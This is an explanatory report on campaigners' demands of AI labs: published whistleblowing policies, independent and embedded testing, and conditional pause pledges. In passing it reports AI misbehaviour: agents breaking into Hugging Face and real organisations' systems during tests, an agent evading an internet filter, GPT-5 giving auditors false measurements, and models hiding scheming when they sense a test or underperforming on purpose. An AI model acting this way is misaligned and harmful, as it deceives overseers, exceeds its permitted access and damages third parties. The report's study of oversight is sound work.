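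Google's score was almost as high, although it had not published a whistleblowing policy. FLI also gives credit for what companies say in its survey, and Google answered in detail. It said it acknowledged reports within 7 days, reached an outcome within 90, and let staff go to regulators if it missed a deadline. An employee can't hold Google to a survey answer as they could to a published policy. FLI doesn't seem to have relied entirely on the answer, because it gave Google 0 for prompt acknowledgement.

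Publishing has little effect on the quality score. Accessibility is one of eight items in the first of five areas, so if Google raised its accessibility score from 2 to 10 by publishing, its quality score would rise by only 8 / 8 / 5 = 0.2. Tracking outcomes properly is one of five items under governance, and going from 0 to 10 on it would add 0.4. FLI rates publication separately, and campaigners can use that rating to check whether a company has met their demand.

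The grades also involve judgement. AIWI counted two-way anonymous communication among the strengths of OpenAI's 2024 policy. FLI gave OpenAI 10 for this feature in mid-2025 but 0 a year later, when a much longer policy was in force.

### When a company's conduct contradicts its policy

Meta's score more than doubled in the first half of 2026. The company told FLI that it protected staff who reported breaches of its AI safety framework and was developing an anonymous reporting procedure.

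In its Index, FLI faulted Meta for its non-disparagement agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of global public policy and author of the memoir *Careless People*. Meta took her to arbitration, where an emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. FLI found no statement from Meta that such agreements can't block safety-related whistleblowing. An AI researcher there therefore has little reason to expect gentler treatment after a public warning, although Meta could argue that a memoir is very different from an internal safety report.

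OpenAI's policy faced a harder test around the start of October 2026, when the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

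OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied that it had ever fired anyone for raising concerns.

AIWI had called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's, but outsiders can't tell from it which side of the dispute is right. Reviewers had already noticed two gaps. In January AIWI pointed out that the policy described no way to appeal, for instance to the board's Safety and Security Committee. After losing their jobs, the three researchers addressed their open letter to that committee, among others. FLI also gave OpenAI 0 for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google each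 got 10. That protection might not have settled this dispute, because Korbak says talking to METR was part of his job.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing the three safety researchers, its remaining staff can't see them and may decide to keep quiet. The researchers said they feared this, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

### Whether a nearly free demand is worth making

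AIWI says companies lose nothing by publishing their whistleblowing policies, since these describe procedures and contain no trade secrets. A company therefore can't easily cite commercial secrecy as a reason to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have used the secrecy argument against laws with whistleblower protections, according to The Information, but it applies to what a whistleblower might disclose, not to the policy itself.

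Publishing a whistleblower policy does have small drawbacks for a company. Lawyers have to review the text, critics may find gaps in it, and a dismissed employee can quote it. A company that expects little credit for publishing may therefore decide against it, so a refusal is suspicious but doesn't prove that the policy is bad. The company that sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter was apparently concerned about more than a few hours of legal work.

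Publishing a whistleblowing policy takes a company little effort, but employees may benefit more than that suggests. In AIWI's interviews, many insiders didn't know or understand their company's whistleblowing system, and one said it felt uncomfortable to ask. Another former insider said managers would automatically learn who had attended training on it. Employees can read a public policy without revealing that they are thinking of using it, and can show it to a lawyer before they do. AIWI recommends getting independent legal advice before raising a serious concern internally.

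If campaigners treat publication as their main goal, a company can easily publish its whistleblower policy, earn a better rating and keep every term that discourages staff from speaking up. Campaigners can reduce this risk by asking for the policy and the first year's outcome figures together, with a deadline for each.

Those figures can be hard to interpret, because few reports could mean that little is wrong or that nobody trusts the system. A George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies, cited by AIWI, found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines. A campaign that criticised a developer for a high number of reports could therefore discourage the behaviour it wants. Campaigners would learn more from the share of whistleblowers who left within a year, or from an anonymous staff survey. FLI's standard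 for good practice is that at least 70 percent of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. At a small company, even these figures could help managers identify individuals, so an outside auditor may have to collect them and publish only ranges.

Of the four demands, dropping non-disparagement terms probably best combines a real constraint with a way to check compliance. The company gives up a legal means of acting against its critics, and every departing employee can see whether it has done so. Anthropic publicly renounced such clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. OpenAI told FLI in late 2025 that it used them only in specific cases where both sides agreed not to disparage each other, though its confidentiality terms could still restrict some public disclosures.

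A campaign could ask each company to publish its standard exit agreement and to send former staff a signed release from any earlier promise not to criticise the company on safety. The release should also cover confidentiality terms that would prevent them from warning the public about a serious danger, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. Former employees could confirm they had received the release, and it would be hard for the company to take back, unlike a policy that management can rewrite.

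## Demands for independent testing before release

A whistleblower can report only what someone inside the company has noticed. Campaigners also want outsiders to test each new model before release, in case staff have missed a danger or played it down. The testers give the model questions and tasks to find out what it can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and how it behaves, such as whether it lies or ignores instructions.

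A company can meet a loosely worded demand for "third-party testing" with very little effort. Of the five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, all except Z.ai said they had commissioned outside tests of their best model before releasing it. An outsider can't tell from those answers how long the testers had or how much they could examine.

### The terms that decide what a test is worth

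Companies usually choose their testers and often pay them. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it pays testers for their time, checks their independence first and never ties payment to their conclusions. A tester that wants more work from the company still has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI listed only three of its testers as having no financial ties to it: METR, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Even unpaid testers need the company's permission for access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes this as part of a "lopsided power dynamic".

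Testers also need the right version of the model. OpenAI gave testers early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as the launch candidates. Google DeepMind told FLI that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it, and had not mentioned them in the model card. Small changes may be harmless, but outsiders can't judge that unless they know about the changes.

Testing a model just before launch is too late to catch dangers inside the company. OpenAI told FLI that outside testers finished only after its own staff were using the model widely. As Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

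The depth of access determines what a tester can learn. FLI's survey distinguishes five levels:

- the ordinary interface, with the filters that customers face;
- the same interface with the filters off;
- a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests;
- an interface for retraining the model without safety checks;
- direct access to the model's weights or internal activity.

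At the first level, a filter may block a dangerous answer that the model would still give to someone who bypassed the filter or stole the weights. Google DeepMind reported the second level. OpenAI reported the third, and also let testers who needed it read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

In three days, a tester can run little more than the tests it already has. A month would also give it time to follow up a strange result. Two companies told FLI that the longest continuous access any tester got was more than two weeks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent only six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered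 far less reliable than human researchers.

A tester who finds a danger can't warn anyone if the contract forbids it. OpenAI's testers may freely publish their own tests of a released model, but they need approval to publish pre-release results, and OpenAI has the final say over its system cards. METR has published a report after such a review and said that the review did not change its conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of what testers found. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company would not name its testers.

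FLI did not ask whether a bad test result could stop a release. If it cannot, the test informs the company but does not constrain it. The two invented agreements below differ on this and every other term.

| Term | Nominal agreement | Strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tester | The company picks, and can drop the tester at any time | The company picks from a list kept by outsiders, for a fixed two years |
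| Payment | The company pays for each test | A fund that several developers pay into |
| Version | One early version | Versions from before wide internal use, and the exact version for release |
| Access | Public interface, filters on | Helpful-only version, chain of thought and training records |
| Time | 3 working days | 30 working days, with more if the tester finds something |
| Publication | The company writes a summary | The tester publishes its own report, and says if the company removed anything |
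| Bad result | The company "takes it into account" | No release until the tester confirms that a fix works |

Either agreement would satisfy a demand for "third-party testing", but the nominal one requires almost nothing of the company, while the strong one could take up six weeks of a launch schedule, or more if the model fails. Campaigners can verify most of the terms by asking the tester, provided the company lets the tester answer.

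### Government and private testers

OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with these two government bodies. Both tested whether GPT-5.5 could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. AISI also got prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards and could read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, which made weak points easier to find. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits the two bodies with "concrete improvements" to its systems. Outsiders can't easily confirm OpenAI's account, since the company says the two bodies prefer to keep some of their full findings private.

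Private testers tend to specialise; Apollo Research, for example, looks for deception. Google DeepMind named Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same three it had belatedly named for Gemini 2.5. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model, tested before its 2025 release, sometimes gave auditors false measurements and broke explicit promises, though it deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier o3. Apollo assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for similar behaviour in July 2026, according to its *Scheming research*.

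METR also reviews companies' arguments that their models are safe, and its reviews of Anthropic's reports show that an outsider can publish unwelcome findings about a company that gave it access. Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. It was harsher about Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research, which it found did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small and badly framed survey of how people used the model.

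METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies instead of single models and was not tied to any release. It examined whether AI agents inside a company could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. The companies approved which non-public evidence it could disclose but, according to METR, had no editorial control.

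There are few independent testing organisations, and they are small. METR declined to test GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked the capacity and had a longer assessment of OpenAI under way. If a campaign demands METR's approval for every model, METR may be unable to provide it. The campaign would do better to set a standard that several testers could meet.

### The embedded-evaluator pledge

Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, called on the industry to slow down. His first step was to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

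Anthropic and OpenAI then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

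Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it.

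The arrangement Anthropic announced with METR on 15 October was much stronger. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR staff got desks, company equipment and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR is so far the only evaluator on the top level of a three-level system. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators on the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Campaigners who hear that Anthropic has "embedded" another evaluator should ask which level it is on.

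OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo published its main terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so outsiders can compare these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
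|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of risk staff, but no customer data, privileged legal messages or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
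| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others if OpenAI is involved | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

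The other two OpenAI assessments are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a smaller task than METR had proposed. Goodfire is more like a consultant than an inspector, because it will study the inner workings of models during training mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

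OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The company replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI and Transluce have agreed on a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

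Some terms make these limits easier to see. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Campaigners could demand these disclosure rights for every tester. A company gives up little by granting them, and without them readers may mistake a restricted test for a thorough one.

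### Objections to letting outsiders in

Companies worry that outsiders could leak the model weights. Most testing doesn't require sharing them, because testers can question even a helpful-only model through an interface. For deeper work, evaluators can work in the company's offices on its machines, as Transluce's staff will. Testers also need to keep their questions confidential, because a company that sees them could train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential testing arrangement in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, Google can't see the evaluator's prompts.

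Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator can't forget what they learned at one lab when they work at another. METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. The companies and evaluators have also discussed barring anyone from working inside two labs at once. But details of how a company trained its model may be commercially valuable and also necessary for judging the risk. An agreement should therefore list in advance what the company may withhold, and let the evaluator say publicly when it thinks the company has withheld too much.

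A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would otherwise. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo, models often became more aware of being tested, and this awareness can hide scheming without changing the model's underlying aims, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*.

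This makes a clean result less reassuring. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model would seriously misbehave in use, and that a test exposes 80 percent of such models and never wrongly accuses a safe one. These figures are invented. After a clean result, the chance that the model is a bad one falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

If half the models that the test would have exposed recognise it and behave, the test catches only 40 percent. The chance after a clean result is then

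(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 13%

Testers can partly correct for evaluation awareness by reading the chain of thought for signs that the model suspects a test, and by examining what it did when staff used it for real work. Apollo plans to look at OpenAI's internal use partly for this reason. Both methods need deeper access than an ordinary pre-release test, so evaluation awareness is a stronger objection to shallow testing than to testing in general. It matters less for capability tests if the model performs as well as it can, but models can also underperform on purpose.

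Testing itself did harm in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had broken into real organisations' systems. In one external test that OpenAI described, a setup error left the test environment connected to the internet, and the model attacked a real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Anthropic paused external hacking tests after its own incidents and later resumed them with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

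These incidents are a good reason to restrict where hacking tests take place, but a weaker reason to exclude outside testers, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own evaluations. A company that stopped testing would still have a model capable of such attacks and would know less about it. A demand for outside testing should specify who checks that the environment is sealed before the test starts, who monitors the test and can stop it, and how soon the company must tell anyone affected. Small testers may not be able to contain the most capable models, but they could still design the test and let a government body or the developer host it.

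### Attaching a decision to the result

METR found that Anthropic's case on automated research was inadequate, but could only publish that opinion. The evaluators at OpenAI can take a disagreement over access or redactions to executives and a board committee, but this does not let them delay a model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can overrule even its own Safety Advisory Group.

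Access can still influence a company. Engineers may fix a flaw once someone shows it to them, and executives may hold back a model to avoid an embarrassing report. But they are most likely to ignore a warning when a delay would be expensive, which is when a campaign most needs them to listen. To constrain the company, the agreement needs a decision rule that states beforehand what follows from a bad result. For example:

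> If the tester finds that the model exceeds a danger threshold in the company's safety framework, the company will not release it or extend its internal use until the tester confirms that new safeguards work. If the tester has not responded within 20 working days of receiving the safeguards, the company may proceed after publishing the original finding.

The second sentence prevents a slow tester from blocking a model's release forever. The rule also depends on a threshold clear enough for the tester to apply, and many frameworks lack one.

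If testers had this power, companies would have much more reason to pick lenient ones, so the terms for choosing and paying testers would matter more than they do when testers only give advice. False alarms would also do more harm, because a strict rule would sometimes hold back a harmless model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results apply much beyond the settings of the test.

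Amodei has accepted that outsiders should be able to stop a release, at least if the law applies to every developer. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, The Decoder reported. Few companies are likely to let a nonprofit block their launches while rivals can keep releasing models.

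A campaign could ask for a weaker rule first. The company could still overrule a tester, but before launch it would have to publish the tester's warning, its own reasons for going ahead and the name of the executive who decided. Dangerous details could stay private. Outsiders could check the dates, and the tester could confirm that the company had reported its warning accurately. The rule would place no burden on the company until a tester objected, so Anthropic and OpenAI could add it to their existing agreements without waiting for the science of testing to improve.

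## Demands for binding and conditional pauses

A developer that has to publish a tester's warning can still launch the model, whereas a pause would require it to stop training. Of all the campaigners' demands, this would set a company back the most, because it would fall further behind its rivals every week. Campaigners and companies have attached various conditions to the demand to make it easier to accept.

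### Four kinds of pause

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) 2023 letter asked for an unconditional pause, whether or not anyone had found a danger. Its signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors" (quoted by williamkiely on the LessWrong forum). They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly.

A threshold-triggered pause starts only when a model becomes too capable for its developer's safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. A company can also promise to stop only while it is ahead, so that the pause lapses when a rival catches up. Stop the AI Race demands a mutually conditional pause, in which each company stops if all the others do.

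| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Judge | Check | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional halt (FLI's 2023 letter) | None | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None named | "Verifiable", with no method given | At least six months have passed |
| Threshold-triggered pause (Anthropic, 2023) | A model needs safeguards the company lacks | The company's own training and releases | The company | The company's reports on its tests | The safeguards are ready |
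| Pause that lapses if a rival catches up (Anthropic, 2026) | A highly capable model, with no rival close behind | The company's own development and releases | The company | The company's risk reports, which outsiders sometimes review | The company can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or it loses its lead |
| Mutually conditional pause (Stop the AI Race) | Every other major lab "credibly" does the same | Frontier development | None named | None named | Not stated |

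Each condition added to a pause commitment makes it easier for a company to accept, but also gives the company another way to avoid stopping. An unconditional pause has the fewest loopholes, and companies rejected it almost at once. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was asked why he couldn't email his engineers and tell them to pause. He questioned what that would achieve if others carried on, and said there was no effective way to pause without governments.

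### How Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a threshold-triggered pledge. In it, the company publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

The main reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives against a company pausing alone is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

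Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change:

- Its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished.
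- The US government had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and federal discussion of AI safety had made little progress.
- One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had described a level of security designed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and as likely to require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic said it could have solved the problem by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

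Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. Both involve what Anthropic calls a highly capable model, one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument, and it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

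Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race if one competitor is careless, or if it can't tell whether any competitor is. People who worry about an AI race usually have this situation in mind.

The trigger has also become narrower. Anthropic's working test for the relevant level of ability was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company says it wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would be without them. For example, if progress without AI tools would have fallen to half of last year's pace, and the tools doubled it back to that pace, the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well continue without speeding up. But this means the trigger doesn't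 measure how much research AI is doing, which would disappoint campaigners who expected it to.

In April Anthropic added a reminder, which it described as a clarification, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. It also says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover, but outsiders cannot check how seriously executives considered a pause.

### What the old pledge was worth

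Anthropic had never promised to pause in all circumstances. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy broadened this exception to cover any rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, since anyone might become such a rival. Anthropic's board could also rewrite the policy, and under version 3.0 the company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

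Many people nevertheless believed the pledge was firm, partly because Anthropic's staff told them so. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collected these exchanges and concluded that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. He also saw a real difference between the old exception and the new policy. The exception let Anthropic relax its safeguards after a rival had gone ahead without them, if Anthropic's own models would add little risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic is willing to reach the dangerous level first.

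Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should still be held accountable for the promise. Williams and Freund reached a milder verdict. They saw three options for Anthropic:

1. Keep the pledge, and fall behind if it ever had to pause.
2. Keep the pledge and use the exception when the time came, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added.
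3. Drop the pledge openly, and publish more about the risks.

They preferred the third, and had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But they noted that a real pause would have shown the public that the company took the danger seriously, while a report in which it admitted to an unacceptable risk and justified the release anyway would have much less effect. They suggested that Anthropic could also have added promises less burdensome than a pause, such as requiring its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

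The pledge changed Anthropic's conduct but never caused a pause. To comply, the company developed increasingly accurate filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on its stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. It says it did this "at reasonable costs". The higher levels looked much more demanding, and Anthropic gave up the pledge before reaching them. This fits the pattern that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom found in arms control, where states mostly kept the agreements that required little of them. Campaigners can reasonably expect a threshold-triggered pause to speed up safeguards that a company can manage, but it is a much weaker protection at the level where the company would have to stop.

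The Future of Life Institute (FLI) described the pause pledges of four leading developers, including Anthropic, as "weakened or voided". One reviewer found that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backtracked. Reviewers feared that standards would fall at every company if each could relax its own whenever its rivals did. The word "voided" is contestable, because FLI supports a pause and its reviewers were judging policy wording, but Anthropic's own text confirms the finding in its case.

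FLI asked Anthropic to reverse the change. Restoring the 2025 wording would also restore the exception for reckless rivals and leave Anthropic as the judge of its own models. Campaigners who want the pledge back would do better to ask for a new one that names an outside judge.

### Promising to stop if everyone stops

Stop the AI Race accepts Anthropic's argument that a lone pause might achieve little. It asks companies to promise to pause if their rivals do too, so a company can't refuse on the ground that it would fall behind.

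Executives have come close to agreeing to a pause. Demis Hassabis supported one in principle, which PauseAI publicised, but he was giving his own opinion, and the campaign wants a commitment from his company. In July 2026 he went further and proposed a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the leading labs could coordinate a slowdown, Semafor reported. His proposal includes a trigger for slowing down and a body that could judge whether it has been met, both of which Stop the AI Race's demand lacks.

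The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared the same month, and had 1,134 signatories when The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* covered it. The signatories wanted Washington to back an international framework, and accepted that no company or country would slow down alone. Among the critics, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs held back. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the chief executives who signed were acting in bad faith: "It is their company. They could just stop."

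A mutually conditional promise partly answers Catalini's objection, because American labs would not have to stop until the Chinese labs had. But it also gives every lab, Chinese or American, a veto. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". If he refused to join, no other lab's promise would take effect.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. FLI objected that these endorsements depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at once on identical, verifiable terms. It also objected that no company has committed to going first. The endorsements also don't define what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the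 AI race* (2026), lab leaders were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

FLI's objection applies to the campaign's own demand too. "Does the same" could mean that the other labs have promised to pause or that they have actually paused. If it means they have paused, every chief executive could sign and all of them could keep training, each waiting for the others, without anyone breaking a promise. A better demand would set a common starting date:

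> We will stop training any model more capable than our best released one, 30 days after the last company on this list has signed the same promise. The pause continues as long as the named inspector confirms each month that every signatory has stopped. It ends after six months unless we all renew it.

The list would name the companies, so that nobody could argue about who counts as a major lab. The clause still needs a measure of "more capable" that a company can't easily get around, and an inspector whom both American and Chinese companies would admit. Six months is arbitrary, but chips would keep improving during a very long pause on training, and many more companies might be able to train a dangerous model when the pause ended.

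### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether such a promise would hold depends on what the developers want. Suppose two developers each choose between pausing and racing, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome for a developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the other pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
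| It pauses while the other races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 by pausing together. A conditional promise to pause doesn't solve this, because each developer is tempted to cheat as soon as the other has stopped.

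Inspection can solve it. If an inspector catches a cheat with probability *q*, and a cheat who is caught loses *F* points, secretly racing is worth 4 − *qF*. Pausing is worth 3, so each developer prefers to pause when

*qF* > 1

The penalty has to be worth more than 2 points if the chance of detection is 50 percent, and more than 10 points if the chance is 10 percent.

In the assurance game, each developer prefers a joint pause to winning the race, perhaps because it fears what the winner might build. It only needs to be confident that the other will stop. If it thinks the other will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is better when *p* is above 50 percent. A mutually conditional promise suits this game because it removes the risk of pausing alone, which is the outcome both developers fear most.

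In July, Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, while the executives who say they would stop if others did are describing an assurance game. Their statements don't show which description is right, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also benefits when its rival pauses and so has reason to speak favorably about pausing. Agreeing to inspection in advance would be better evidence, since a company that means to cheat has much more to lose from inspection than one that means to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken a small step in that direction by deciding to let in embedded evaluators, though those evaluators aren't there to verify a pause.

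More than two companies make agreement harder. If six developers each have an 80 percent chance of joining, and they decide independently, the chance that all six join is

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

For the chance that all six join to exceed 50 percent, each would need about an 89 percent chance of joining, so a campaign could persuade almost all of them and still get no pause.

The developers' decisions are probably linked, though. If all six would follow an agreement between the US and China, and such an agreement had an 80 percent chance, the chance that all six join would also be 80 percent. Conditional promises are designed to create such links, since each signature removes one of the remaining companies' reasons to refuse. This is a good reason to seek the promises even while agreement looks unlikely, and to approach governments at the same time.

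Campaigners could also relax the condition. If the pause took effect when any five of the six had joined, its chance under the same independent 80 percent assumption would rise to

0.8⁶ + 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 ≈ 66%

The five companies that paused would then have to tolerate one rival that kept going. They might accept that if the rival were far behind, but not if it were in the lead. The promise could therefore name two or three companies that must take part and require only most of the others to join.

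### The pauses companies made in 2026

While executives discussed a joint pause, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work, each time after an incident or a warning about a particular model.

| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind for longer | OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August |
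| OpenAI, August | It couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | OpenAI began a limited release of Astra on 3 September |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models broke into real organisations during hacking tests | External hacking tests, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks | Anthropic resumed the tests with new controls |
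| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in added safeguards |

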